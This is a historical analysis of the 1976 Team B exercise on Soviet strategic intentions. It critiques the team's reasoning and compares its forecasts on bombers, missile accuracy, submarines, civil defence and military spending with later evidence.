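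Team B treated Soviet behaviour in a similar way. It agreed that Soviet leaders had been cautious and had repeatedly backed away from confrontations with the United States, sometimes accepting humiliation. It attributed this to military weakness and predicted that they would become bolder as they grew stronger. Later events could have contradicted that prediction, but in 1976 it allowed Team B to count Soviet risk-taking in the Middle East and Angola as support for its theory without counting Soviet restraint against it.

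The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles raises the same difficulty. The estimators thought the Soviets had become dissatisfied with such defences. Team B suggested that Moscow's signature showed how highly it rated the American system. If signing the treaty and refusing it would both have shown an interest in missile defence, Moscow's decision was no evidence either way.

The report's other weakness is its documentation. Team B's case depended on Soviet doctrine, but the released text quotes only a few sentences of military theory, a 1969 civil defence manual and the title of an eighteenth-century field marshal's treatise. Censors removed passages, which may have included some sources. Still, Team B quoted the American estimates on page after page but usually gave no reference for what it said Soviet leaders believed. The CIA's staff, who read the uncensored version,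 called Team B's alternative view "asserted, not documented".

### From weapons to a war-winning aim

In Part Two, Team B tried to show that Soviet weapons programmes confirmed its findings about Soviet doctrine. It argued that the programmes went well beyond what deterrence required, but made sense if Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war and come out ahead. It concluded that they did want that ability and placed a high priority on getting it.

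The first step depends on how much force deterrence requires, which was in dispute. Team B also undermined this step in passing when it criticised the estimators for considering only whether each side could retaliate devastatingly. It pointed out that American force requirements, too, exceeded what such retaliation needed. If the United States built more than assured destruction demanded and still wanted mainly to deter, the Soviet Union could have done the same.

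The last step is valid only if Soviet leaders would have been less likely to pursue these programmes if they had other aims. Soviet command posts are a good test. Team B reported that American intelligence had identified over 700 facilities protected against nuclear blast, and called this clear evidence of a war-fighting aim rather than mutual deterrence. But a government that only wants to deter also needs protected command posts, because otherwise a first strike could kill everyone able to order retaliation. On 25 August Graham himself had said that the Soviets wanted a "second strike capability", which is what deterrence requires.

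Team B relied on the fact that the United States had protected far fewer of its own command posts than the Soviet Union had. The contrast is suggestive, but inferring from it that the two governments had different aims assumes that a Soviet government interested only in deterrence would have built what the American government built. That assumption is another case of mirror-imaging.

Civil defence was better evidence. Under mutual assured destruction each side leaves its people exposed, so a serious effort to shelter them suggests that a government does not accept the doctrine. Team B described shelters, evacuation drills and hardened factories, and called the effort an "unmistakable clue" to Soviet doctrine on nuclear war. But it wrote that the US government had made no concerted effort to study the programme. Nobody could yet have known how well the shelters and drills would protect the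 population. A government that merely feared an attack might also want them.

Team B's best reply to such objections was that they considered each programme separately. It accused the estimators of dismissing each programme as minor and so missing the "cumulative effect" of them all. Considering the cumulative effect is sound when each piece of evidence favours the same explanation at least slightly. Suppose that each of five programmes were twice as likely to exist if Soviet leaders wanted to win a nuclear war as if they wanted only to deter one. If the programmes were independent of one another, together they would multiply the odds of the war-winning explanation by 32. But if each were equally likely on either explanation, the odds would not change, however many programmes Team B listed. The programmes were not independent either, since a single decision to spend more on the armed forces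 could have produced several of them.

Team B did not make this kind of comparison. Its members wrote their papers in Graham's format, which covered the estimators' position, the evidence, an analysis and a forecast, but did not require a section on other explanations for the evidence. Some papers included one anyway. The paper on the Backfire lists reasons to think that the Soviets intended the bomber for Europe and China rather than the United States: they had few tanker aircraft, had done little refuelling, flew fairly short missions and had not staged the planes to Arctic bases. It then argues that they probably wanted a plane that could do both jobs, since they already had a smaller one well suited to attacking NATO. This argument is reasonable, and it is more persuasive than the paper on command posts because the reader can see the evidence against it.

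### The submarine detector that nobody had seen

The weakest inference in the report concerns anti-submarine warfare. American missile submarines were the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive a first strike, and navies usually hunt submarines by listening for them. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on other methods, which might detect a submarine's magnetic field or wake. The estimators had seen this research, but each year from 1971 they had concluded that the Soviets could not find submarines in the open ocean on the scale needed. In 1975 they judged that the Soviets had "little potential" for success within ten years.

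Team B wrote that, given the size of the Soviet effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have put some non-acoustic systems into service, and would add more in the next few years.

Here Team B treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The estimators' explanation was that the research had not succeeded. In that case there would be no system to see, so failing to see one should make its existence less likely. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that a system exists, and thinks that American intelligence would have had an even chance of spotting it by now. After finding nothing, the analyst should lower the figure to about 11 per cent. If the system were completely undetectable, the figure would stay at 20 per cent, so finding nothing would not raise it in either case.

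A defender of Team B would need to know how the research was going to argue that so much spending was almost bound to produce something, and that a secret success was therefore more likely than a failure. But according to the paper, it was written without access to the intelligence collected since 1974 and relied on general background and on references in the estimates. The Navy tightly controlled much of the relevant material.

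Team B made a better argument for a weaker conclusion, that Soviet success within ten years should not be ruled out. Anderson had made the same objection in 1975, but Team B added a new reason, that American experts understood these methods poorly. It then wrote that the probability of Soviet success was certainly not zero, as it took the estimate to imply, though the estimators had written "little potential", not "none". It also proposed a full review of the evidence under national authority, by scientists "of indisputable neutrality as concerns the outcome". Team B thus wanted neutral reviewers for a technical question on which it had come close to a conclusion without them, but it did not suggest them for the larger question of Soviet aims.

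### A threat cresting in 1980 to 1983

In the report's summary, Team B gave its most precise warning, of "a relatively short term threat cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983", and complained that the drafts of the new estimate did not take it seriously. Team B reasoned that the Soviet build-up was a heavy economic and political burden, which would become harder to bear if the Soviet bloc's economy kept falling short of its hopes. The West might also recognize the danger and reverse the trend. Moscow might therefore be most dangerous while its lead lasted.

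This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. In the paper on economic constraints, which grew out of a draft by Graham, Team B argued that competition from the civilian economy had not yet limited Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. Part One describes Soviet leaders as essentially uninterested in raising living standards. If that was right, disappointed consumers were unlikely to force them to act by 1983. The possibility of a Western recovery is consistent with the rest of the report, but it does not explain why the date would be 1983.

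Team B did not explain how it chose those years. The estimators had already written in 1975 that Soviet missiles would probably pose a major threat to Minuteman in the early 1980s, so the team may have taken the date from them. Judging when a threat "crests" also requires comparing the two sides' strength, but the team wrote in its introduction that it did not attempt to compare Soviet and American forces. In Part Three it made a looser claim, that within ten years Soviet leaders might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly. The word "say" does indicate that the dates were a guess, but busy officials often read only the summary.

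### Disagreements that the report smoothed over

The minutes show more doubt among the members than the report does. On 8 September Graham said that the Soviets did not rule out war as a continuation of politics, and that they were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a "fringe benefit". Vogt thought they would rather avoid war. In his view, they had made their nuclear forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use its own in defence of territory, which would let them take Europe with conventional forces. If Graham was right, the most urgent problem was whether America could withstand a nuclear attack, but if Vogt was right, it was the defence of Europe.

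Both opinions appear in the report, in different places. The paper on civil defence, which Graham first drafted, describes deterrence as a "derivative function" of forces built for war. Part Three contains something close to Vogt's view: Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war if at all possible, and relied on nuclear weapons to inhibit Western counteractions. Team B joined the two by writing that Moscow hoped to win by other means but was preparing for a third world war as if it were unavoidable. The two positions are compatible, but a reader would not have known from the report that the members had disagreed about which purpose shaped the Soviet forces.

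Pipes later wrote that Part Three caused heated exchanges, that the members edited it repeatedly to reach a consensus, and that for a while they expected to need separate majority and minority statements. The finished report attributes only one opinion to "some members", and it concerns Washington rather than the Soviet Union. These members thought that civilian intelligence agencies played down threats out of rivalry with the military ones. Graham had complained on 25 August that the estimating process forced compromises on controversial issues. Team B compromised in much the same way, and unlike the agencies it did not print its dissents.

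Welch and Wolfowitz disagreed about how likely the Soviets were to hide a missile capability. On 8 September Van Cleave presented a paper on the possibility that Soviet submarines could fire missiles on a low, flat path, which would shorten the warning time before an attack. Graham thought the agencies could reasonably expect to detect any tests of such a missile. When Vogt asked why the Soviets would not want this capability, Welch called it mysterious. Wolfowitz said that hiding important capabilities was part of the Soviet philosophy, and Welch replied that they had little to gain by hiding this one.

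The final report has no separate paper on the subject, so Welch's objection may have had some effect. Team B did use the idea of concealment elsewhere. In its paper on mobile missiles, the team warned that the Soviets could turn the medium-range SS-20 into an intercontinental missile by adding a third stage. According to the paper, nobody in the agencies disputed that this was feasible. The team then forecast that the Soviets would continue to conceal how many components they produced. At the September meeting, a participant whose name the censors removed had said that Soviet motives were hard to determine, since the design might be meant to help the missiles survive an attack. Graham answered that the evidence pointed to numbers. The published forecast does not mention the participant's doubt.

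Anti-satellite weapons are a milder case. Welch had drafted that paper, and the version in the report is cautious. It lists the Soviet system's limitations and states that the system's purpose "cannot be determined". The list of main points at the front of Part Two presented the system as stronger evidence of Soviet "determination" to develop weapons of high military value than the estimators had allowed. When the members discussed the anti-satellite draft at the September meeting, Pipes proposed dropping a subject if they saw no threat in it, though Graham objected. Choosing topics that way produces a list of threats, even if each paper is accurate.

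In its recommendations to PFIAB, Team B asked the estimators to set out every reasonable interpretation of the evidence, briefly discuss what supported and weakened each, and assess how likely each was. That format would have suited Team B's own report too. Team B could reply that its report, unlike the estimators' work, was an advocate's brief. But it also recommended that future outside teams send their reports straight to the President and the Secretaries of State and Defense, and that other agencies see them only afterwards, with no power to revise them. The President would then have received an advocate's case before anyone had answered it.

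### The meeting with Team A

The two teams worked separately for about two months and exchanged drafts in late October. On 5 November they met at CIA headquarters in Langley, in a room crowded with intelligence officers. Pipes later wrote the only detailed account of what happened, in defence of his team.

By Pipes's account, Stoertz sat at the back and left the opening to his junior staff, some of them barely out of graduate school. They faced generals, professors and former senior officials. Team A's first speaker had just begun criticising Team B's draft when a member of Team B asked him a question he could not answer. He sat with his mouth open for what seemed to Pipes a very long time. Stoertz stepped in to help, but Pipes thought the agency was "badly mauled", and he wrote that the press later described the meeting as a disaster for Team A.

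Pipes did not record the question. He granted that the young analysts would have felt intimidated even if they had had a better case. His account is therefore mainly evidence about rank and debating skill, and only weak evidence about Soviet intentions. A written exchange would have been a better test, because a junior analyst can take a week to find the answer to a general's question. The rules provided for one, but it came too late to affect the estimate.

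On 2 December the leaders of both teams presented their findings to PFIAB. Team B met the same day and discussed how to reach a wider audience. Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official, had refused to declassify the report. Pipes wanted PFIAB to circulate it as widely as possible, and suggested publishing articles on the subject that left out the secret material. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit it.

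### What changed in the 1976 estimate

Team B's main target was the 1975 estimate, which was less complacent than the dispute might suggest. The table compares passages from the estimate, as Team B quoted or summarised them, with the team's own conclusions.

| Question | 1975 estimate | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Do Soviet leaders seek nuclear superiority? | An "elusive question" | "Little reasonable doubt" that they do |
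| Will Soviet missiles threaten Minuteman? | Probably a major threat in the early 1980s | Accepts this, but finds the overall judgment too comfortable |
| Can the Soviets find American missile submarines? | Little potential for success in ten years | No basis for a forecast; they may already have a working system |
| Could they attack and escape devastating retaliation? | They could not expect to in the next ten years | Within ten years they may expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly |

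Pipes found the draft that Team A sent over in October little different from earlier estimates, apart from a few cautionary remarks that he thought the analysts had inserted to protect themselves. Five weeks later, before PFIAB, he listened with "mounting disbelief" as Team A presented an estimate that, by his account, agreed with Team B on all essential points. He strongly suspected that Bush had ordered the revision but admitted he did not know. The *New York Times* headline of 26 December, "New CIA Estimate Finds Soviet Seeks Superiority in Arms", also suggests that the estimators had moved from asking whether Moscow wanted superiority to stating that it did.

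Stoertz denied that there had been a sudden reversal. In his letter to *Commentary* he wrote that the agencies' concern had grown throughout the mid-1970s, mainly because the Soviets kept building after the 1972 arms agreements. He said that some adjustments in 1976 responded to valid points from the three outside teams, but that the estimators had not simply adopted those teams' views, some of which he considered quite extreme. The CIA's staff review also found that the change was slow and came from constant reappraisal of the evidence.

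Team B's own annex supports Stoertz on the direction in which the estimates were moving. It shows that the estimators wrote in the 1973 estimate that the Soviet effort was more than an attempt to keep up, and that in 1975 they themselves raised the possibility of Soviet superiority. The timing favours Pipes. If he described the October and December versions accurately, the analysts changed their text within about five weeks, and it is unlikely that enough new evidence arrived in that time to explain the change. However, the military agencies, which usually wanted a gloomier text, also helped settle the final wording each autumn. Team B probably sped up a change the analysts had already begun, but these accounts do not show how much of the final wording was due to its arguments and how much to pressure from the board or from Bush.

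The team's influence on procedure is easier to trace. Team B had objected that the estimators kept slipping in "net assessments", judgments of how Soviet forces would fare against American ones, without showing the analysis behind them. The CIA's staff checked several recent estimates and found reasonable support for about half of these judgments. They thought the analysts had explained the rest of their reasoning better in 1976. Around the end of January 1977, the Director's office told PFIAB that future estimates would clearly label net assessments and give the basis for each.

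## Which of Team B's findings held up

In his 1986 defence, Pipes complained that his critics had argued about Team B's motives and never asked the most important question, whether the Soviet Union was really seeking nuclear superiority. Senator Malcolm Wallop similarly objected when the Senate committee refused to judge whose estimates were correct, because he thought nobody could assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate. Accuracy is an important test, though not the only one, because a careful forecaster can be unlucky. Much better evidence has appeared since both men wrote.

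Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, compared the declassified estimates with the forces the Soviet Union built. He had once worked on the estimates at the CIA, so he was not neutral, but his figures are specific enough to check. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Kataev kept copies of official documents and notes on the missile programmes, including how far individual warheads landed from their targets in flight tests.

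Claims about weapons are much easier to check than claims about intentions. Analysts can count bombers and measure missile accuracy, but documents and memories give only indirect evidence of what Soviet leaders hoped to do with these weapons. The table therefore covers Team B's claims about Soviet forces and spending, and its forecast of a peak in the threat.

| Subject | Estimators, up to 1975 | Team B, 1976 | Later evidence | Who was closer |
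|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Backfire bombers | Intercontinental bomber force would stay fairly small | Perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984 | Soviet promise to build no more than 30 a year | Estimators |
| Role of the Backfire | Mainly Europe and China | Those targets and the United States | Garthoff: the Soviets deployed it for Europe and Asia | Estimators |
| Medium-range forces | Forecast a decline, then left them out of this estimate from 1970 | Large and growing | Garthoff: the estimates had repeatedly been too low | Team B |
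| Accuracy of the first missiles with several warheads | Typical miss of about 470 metres | Estimators had underestimated Soviet progress | Podvig: 650 to 700 metres | Estimators, though both were wrong |
| Threat peaking in 1980 to 1983 | Danger to Minuteman, but no escape from retaliation | A short-term threat might crest then | Podvig: the Soviets could not have destroyed most of the Minuteman force | Estimators |
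| Mobile SS-16 missile | Small programme, with no mobile version if the two sides signed a new arms treaty | Programme would continue, and SS-20s could become intercontinental | Podvig: about 260 planned, none deployed | Estimators on the outcome |
| Finding American submarines | Little potential within ten years | A system might already be working | No such system has come to light | Estimators |
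| Missile defence and beam weapons | Soviets dissatisfied with existing defences; research was a hedge | No loss of interest; beam weapons likely to join anti-satellite systems | Research continued, but no beam weapon for missile defence entered service | Estimators, mostly |
| Civil defence | Could not prevent massive casualties or economic breakdown | Soviets could probably hold casualties to an acceptable level | No war tested it; US analysts still expected huge economic damage in 1980 | Probably the estimators |
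| Military spending | 6 to 8 per cent of national output | Twice the earlier estimates, and unconstrained by civilian needs | Agencies had already accepted the doubling; cost did limit missile deployment | Team B on the level, neither on the effect |

The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes Garthoff's overall verdict that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms... proved to be wrong". That is about right for most of the weapons, but his own figures show an important exception.

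### Bombers and medium-range forces

In late 1976 the Soviets had just over 20 Backfire bombers at two bases. Team B reported good evidence that they would build a substantial number, perhaps 500 by early 1984, and that a recent factory expansion might allow even more. The factories would have had to deliver 65 to 70 planes a year to reach 500. When Brezhnev signed the second strategic arms treaty (SALT II) with President Carter in June 1979, he confirmed that the Soviets would build no more than 30 a year. At that rate they would have had about 230 by early 1984, less than half of Team B's figure.

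Team B was right that the Backfire could reach the United States if tankers refuelled it in flight. The dispute was about how the Soviets would use it, and Garthoff reports that they deployed it against targets in Europe and Asia, as the CIA had expected. Team B had inferred that the Backfire was also meant to strike the United States, partly because the Soviets already had a smaller bomber, the Fencer, for NATO targets, and partly because they showed signs of turning a transport aircraft into a tanker.

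The estimators had already made a similar mistake about tankers. In 1954 they predicted that the Soviets would have 850 by 1959 to extend the reach of their medium bombers, but the Soviets acquired about 70. Garthoff explains that American analysts assumed Soviet planners cared most about reaching the other superpower, as American planners did. Soviet planners cared at least as much about the American and allied nuclear forces stationed close to their borders.

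The same mistake led the estimators to undercount the weapons meant for Europe and Asia. Between 1954 and 1957 they expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700 jets, but by 1960 it had more than twice that many. In 1960 the estimators thought the Soviets needed 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but by 1964 they had 709.

Team B devoted the last paper in Part Two to this problem. It noted that in 1964 the estimators had forecast that the Soviet long-range air force would cut its medium bombers and tankers from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970. In mid-1976 the force still had 650. In the 1969 estimate, the drafters had justified separating "peripheral" forces by pointing out that the US Defense Department did the same in its planning. Team B called this "unabashed mirror-imaging", so Garthoff was unfair to write that critics of mirror-imaging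 had failed to recognise this example of it.

Team B also correctly predicted that the Soviets would build many SS-20s, which they deployed on a large scale facing Europe in the late 1970s and early 1980s to replace missiles from the early 1960s. But Team B did not apply its argument to the Backfire. If Soviet planners valued forces for Europe and Asia as highly as Team B claimed, they had plenty of use there for two kinds of bomber.

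### Missile accuracy

Podvig treats the teams as one panel, but one of the technical teams, not Pipes's, wrote the outside report on missile accuracy. Pipes's team endorsed the report's finding in a single clause that referred readers to it.

Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its "circular error probable" (CEP), the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads will land. In 1974 the Soviets began deploying missiles whose warheads could each strike a different target. According to a CIA review of February 1976 that Podvig cites, American analysts then agreed on a CEP of about 470 metres for these missiles, and thought that the next generation might reach 280 metres in the early 1980s. After the technical team challenged this consensus, the estimators generally used about 400 metres for the first generation.

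Kataev's papers give an accuracy of 650 to 700 metres for those missiles. The estimators had therefore overrated their accuracy before any outsider saw the data, and the technical team's challenge moved the estimate further from the truth.

American analysts then made a larger error. In October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of the same missiles, and the analysts apparently mistook these for the generation they had expected several years later. They estimated the new versions' CEP at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners, using their own test results, estimated it at 350 to 400. By 1985 American analysts had revised their figure for one of the missiles, the SS-19, from about 220 metres to about 390. The Soviets decided to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres only in 1983 and first deployed them in 1988.

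Even the Soviet figures may overstate the missiles' performance, because the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres and a missile fired at the United States would have had to travel 8,000 to 9,000.

These differences mattered because the fate of a missile silo depends heavily on how close a warhead lands. In the standard formula, the probability that a silo survives one warhead is

(1/2)^((R/CEP)²)

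where R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. In 1981 the estimators gave the Soviets a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo with two warheads. Suppose that they had assumed a CEP of 250 metres and that the true figure was 390. With R unchanged, the chance falls from about 78 per cent to about 46 per cent. This is only a rough calculation, since the official figure also allowed for missiles that failed, but it shows how an error of 140 metres could turn a moderate threat into an apparently overwhelming one.

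Podvig made a fuller calculation from the warheads' actual explosive power and the actual mix of Soviet missiles. He found that it took the Soviets until 1991 to barely reach the capability against Minuteman that American analysts had reported a decade earlier.

### The peak of 1980 to 1983

By the late 1970s many Americans believed that a "window of vulnerability" was coming, a period in which Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force before the United States had deployed new missiles. This belief closely resembled Team B's warning of a threat that would peak between 1980 and 1983. In 1978 American analysts projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 Minuteman silos would survive an attack with two warheads on each. Podvig concluded from the Soviet figures that the window had never existed.

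Team B does not deserve all the blame for this, since the estimators also expected the threat to Minuteman and continued to overrate Soviet accuracy for years after Team B disbanded. The estimators' main reassurance, that the Soviets could not escape retaliation, held up better. In 1980 they calculated that American submarines, bombers and surviving land-based missiles could still destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's economic value. In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible.

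Team B warned of direct Soviet military challenges to vital Western interests, and none came between 1980 and 1983. A defender could say that Team B meant a political danger, in which Soviet leaders would take more risks as their forces grew. The Soviets did invade Afghanistan in December 1979, but Afghanistan was a neighbour that already had a communist government.

### Mobile missiles

Besides warning about converted SS-20s, Team B expected the Soviets to continue with the SS-16, an intercontinental missile with the same first two stages as the SS-20, and to improve its accuracy and give it several warheads. The estimators thought the SS-16 would probably replace only 60 missiles in silos, and that the Soviets would give up the mobile version if they signed another arms treaty.

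As the estimators had expected, the Soviets agreed to eliminate the SS-16 in the SALT II negotiations. Podvig writes that they had been dissatisfied with the missile, whose CEP was about a kilometre. But he also found that in the mid-1970s they had planned to deploy about 260 by 1985, far more than the estimators' figure of 60. Team B was therefore closer to the truth about Soviet plans at the time.

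The Soviets remained interested in mobile missiles. They began deploying a road-mobile intercontinental missile, the Topol, in 1985, and the CIA reported that they began deploying one on railway cars in 1988. Both deployments began well after Team B's predicted peak, and neither missile was an SS-20 with an extra stage.

### Submarines, beams and shelters

The main evidence that the Soviets never learned to find American submarines is that no system of the kind Team B thought might already be in service has come to light. The Scowcroft commission also could hardly have ruled out a disarming attack if its members had believed the Soviet navy could locate the submarines. The estimators' ten-year forecast, which ran to 1985, therefore seems to have been right.

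Team B's narrower complaint, that the forecast was too confident, is harder to judge. Even if the Soviets had had a 15 per cent chance of success, they would most likely have failed, so a single ten-year period cannot show whether the estimators should have written "little potential" or "probably not". Team B's suggestion that a working system might already exist was a much stronger claim, and it looks wrong.

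Team B argued that the Soviets had not lost interest in missile defence, which was probably true. But the estimators had also reported continuing research, so the disagreement was mainly about its purpose and prospects. Team B wrote that the size of the Soviet work on lasers and particle beams was "difficult to overestimate", and thought the Soviets would likely combine such weapons with their anti-satellite system in the foreseeable future. No Soviet beam weapon for missile defence entered service.

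Team B had sound evidence of a Soviet civil defence programme but drew unsound conclusions about its effect. The Soviets reportedly aimed to keep casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million, and Team B saw no reason to think they would fail to keep casualties acceptable if they continued the effort. It relied partly on analyses by the US Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber and missile forces and so had an interest in a high estimate of the threat. No war tested Team B's conclusion, but the 1980 figure of 70 per cent suggests that shelters and hardened factories had not changed the estimators' earlier judgment that the Soviet economy would collapse.

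### Military spending

Team B had a strong complaint about spending. Until 1975 American intelligence put Soviet military spending at 6 to 8 per cent of national output, about the same share as in the United States or lower. Then a source who had seen the Soviet budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate for that year. Team B accused the estimators of resisting higher figures for years, and it was right that the old figures had made the Soviet effort look lighter than it was. But by the time Team B wrote, the agencies had already accepted that their estimates had been wrong by that much for 10 to 12 years.

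The new figures do little to support Team B's view that the civilian economy placed no serious limit on Soviet strategic forces. The United States had counted Soviet missile launchers by satellite, independently of the spending estimates. If the Soviets had spent twice as much as analysts believed on the forces seen by satellite, each weapon had probably cost much more than analysts thought. The forces would then have been a heavier burden on the economy, which is a reason to expect limits sooner.

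Podvig found that limits did exist, and that the main limit on deploying the new missiles was apparently the cost of converting old silos. In 1985 about 40 per cent of Soviet silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, and the strongest could withstand 1,500. American estimates had ranged from 5,000 to 25,000. The Soviets planned to strengthen every silo to 1,500 in the 1990s but do not seem to have done so.

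These facts do not show that the money went to consumers, as the estimators had expected it would. Team B could still have been right that generals and arms factories competed mainly with one another. But Team B had forecast that only technical difficulties and production capacity would limit the Soviets, and cost was limiting them too.

### The estimators' own record

Defenders of Team B rely heavily on the 1960s, when the agencies undercounted Soviet intercontinental missiles. Wohlstetter showed this from the Defense Secretaries' forecasts, and Team B later documented it from the estimates themselves. The undercount is good evidence that the estimators could badly underestimate Soviet forces, but weaker evidence that they generally did. The next table combines Garthoff's figures for the 1950s and early 1960s with Podvig's for the 1970s and 1980s. Podvig took the warhead forecasts from a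 CIA review of its own record, completed in 1989.

| Forecast | What the estimators expected | What the Soviets had | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, made 1955–57 | 700 to 800 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high |
| Medium jet bombers, made 1954–57 | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 | Too low |
| Intercontinental missiles, made 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 in 1961 | Too high |
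| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers, made 1960 | 250 by mid-1961, then steady | 709 in 1964 | Too low |
| Intercontinental missiles, made 1964 | No attempt to match the American number | About 1,250 by 1970, more than the United States | Too low |
| Warheads on intercontinental missiles, made 1974 | 7,000 to 14,000 by the mid-1980s | About 6,450 in 1985 | Too high |
| The same, made 1981–82 | About 10,000 by 1988 | About 6,500 in 1988 | Too high |

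The last two actual figures are sums of the launchers and warhead loads that Podvig lists. The 10,000 forecast assumed that the Soviets would ignore the SALT II limits, which explains part of the error. Still, even the estimators' low figure in 1974 was higher than the number of warheads the Soviets had in 1985.

The estimates were wrong in both directions. Team B was correct that they had been too low for Soviet intercontinental missiles in the 1960s, and it could not have known in 1976 how many warheads the Soviets would deploy. But it wrote that the estimates through 1975 had "tended consistently to underestimate" Soviet programmes, although by 1974 the warhead forecast and the estimate of missile accuracy had already become too high.

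Garthoff found a reason for some of the early overestimates that was unrelated to Soviet doctrine. Analysts thought it prudent to lean towards the worst case, because an underestimate might bring disaster while an overestimate would only provide too much insurance. That reasoning leaves out the cost of the extra weapons and the possibility that the Soviets would build more in response to them.

### Soviet intentions

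Team B claimed that Soviet leaders wanted the greatest superiority they could attain, unrestrained by any idea of "how much is enough?" Soviet planning documents can be used to test this claim about intentions. Podvig found that after a debate in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Soviets planned to have 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the early 1980s and to stay at that level for the rest of the decade. They had a fixed target and kept to it very closely, so they had some idea of how much was enough.

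American land-based missiles carried only about 2,200 warheads in the mid-1970s, so a defender of Team B could argue that the target shows the Soviets sought superiority. But the United States had more strategic warheads overall, because a larger share of its force was on submarines and bombers. Podvig allows that the Soviets may have sought some military advantage, or at least parity, but he attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the arms industry. The Soviets chose to build three different missiles with multiple warheads largely to satisfy their design bureaus and to limit the cost of converting silos.

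Team B's more alarming claim was that the Soviets thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Podvig concluded that they had neither a plan nor the capability to do so. According to him, the Soviets debated in the late 1960s whether to keep a vulnerable force useful mainly for striking first or to build one that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose the second course, then hardened missile electronics against radiation, worked on mobile missiles, and built early-warning radars and satellites.

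Part of this argument has the same weakness as Team B's argument about command posts, because a government that wanted to fight and win a nuclear war would also want its missiles to survive. Podvig has better evidence in a guided warhead that the Soviets were developing in the late 1970s, which would have made their missiles much more accurate against silos. They apparently considered deploying it between 1977 and 1979 but did not. A government preparing a first strike would have had a strong reason to go ahead, although cost or technical trouble might also explain why they didn't.

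In the early 1990s John Hines and two colleagues, working under a Pentagon contract, collected testimony from senior Soviet officers who had planned for nuclear war. According to Podvig, this testimony strongly supported the view that the Soviet Union had not sought a first-strike or war-fighting capability. Retired officers speaking to their former enemies might well prefer to describe their plans as defensive, and Podvig wrote that such testimony needed support from documents. The documents he used provide some support, but they come from one official's collection and concern missile programmes much more than war plans.

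Team B has a better case on how the Soviets intended to fight once a war had begun. Garthoff wrote that from the 1950s Soviet strategy called for an all-out offensive in Western Europe if war came, either to pre-empt an attack they thought was about to begin or to answer one quickly. This agrees with Team B's statement that the Soviets would be ready to strike first if nuclear war seemed imminent. It also agrees with the CIA staff's 1977 finding that Soviet leaders had dropped assured destruction in the mid-1960s.

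But planning to attack once war looks certain is different from wanting to start a war. Garthoff wrote that the available evidence, though inadequate, suggests that Soviet intelligence greatly exaggerated Western hostility and Western plans to begin a war. If that is right, fear could have produced the offensive plans, though Team B had called the idea that Russians were obsessed with security a misconception.

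Pipes had no Soviet archives to use in 1986, and he defended the findings largely by citing Americans who had come to agree with them. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in early 1977 that the evidence showed a Soviet programme to achieve superiority. In 1979 Kissinger told *The Economist* that he had been wrong to adhere to mutual assured destruction. Pipes also cited Moynihan, who wrote in 1978 that the idea that the Soviets meant to surpass the United States had gone from "hearsay to respectability, if not orthodoxy".

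These conversions show how far Team B's view had spread, but they are not independent evidence that it was right. Pipes himself insisted that Brown's "available evidence" could only have been Team B's report and the revised estimate. If so, Brown was repeating Team B's conclusion.

Some later writers have also defended the report. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, an introduction to extracts from the report, describes the intelligence of the period as "divorced from reality" and argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist in American assessments. The introduction cites no Soviet documents on weapons or doctrine. The extracts also omit the sentence in which Team B disclosed that its members had been known for a gloomier view of the threat.

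There is better support for Team B's complaint that the analysts studied what the Soviets were building much more than why. According to *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*, most estimates during Carter's presidency still concentrated on Soviet forces and military intentions and gave little attention to political aims. Podvig quotes the first full estimate after the exercise as stating that the Soviets rejected American ideas of strategic stability. So the estimators had adopted something close to Team B's conclusion about doctrine without doing the wider study of Soviet politics that Team B thought necessary to support it.

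Team B's broadest claim was that Soviet leaders remained committed to dominating the world. Missile tests and production figures cannot settle that. Team B did not assess whether the Soviet leaders would succeed, and it acknowledged that the record of their grand strategy was "often spotty". Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved two years later. These events are weak evidence about what Brezhnev wanted in 1976, because Gorbachev was a different leader with a much weaker economy.

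## Whether the selection caused the errors

Team B was wrong about most of the weapons it forecast, and critics usually blame the way Pipes and Bush's staff chose its members. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticized the selection in February 1978, but it took no position on who had been right about the Soviet Union, so it could not show that the selection had led to mistakes. It claimed only that the selection had settled the conclusion before the members began work. A team chosen that way could still be right by luck, and including a good mix of views would not guarantee a correct forecast.

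To attribute the errors to the selection, one has to compare Team B with reviewers chosen by other people in other ways. Possible comparisons are the two technical teams of 1976 and two panels that reviewed American estimates of foreign missile threats in 1996 and 1998.

### The committee's case

The committee studied the documents and estimates going back to 1959, and interviewed people from both teams, the agencies and PFIAB. It concluded that earlier estimates would have benefited from outside experts and competing assessments. It also thought Team B had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical intelligence, and some useful recommendations about procedure.

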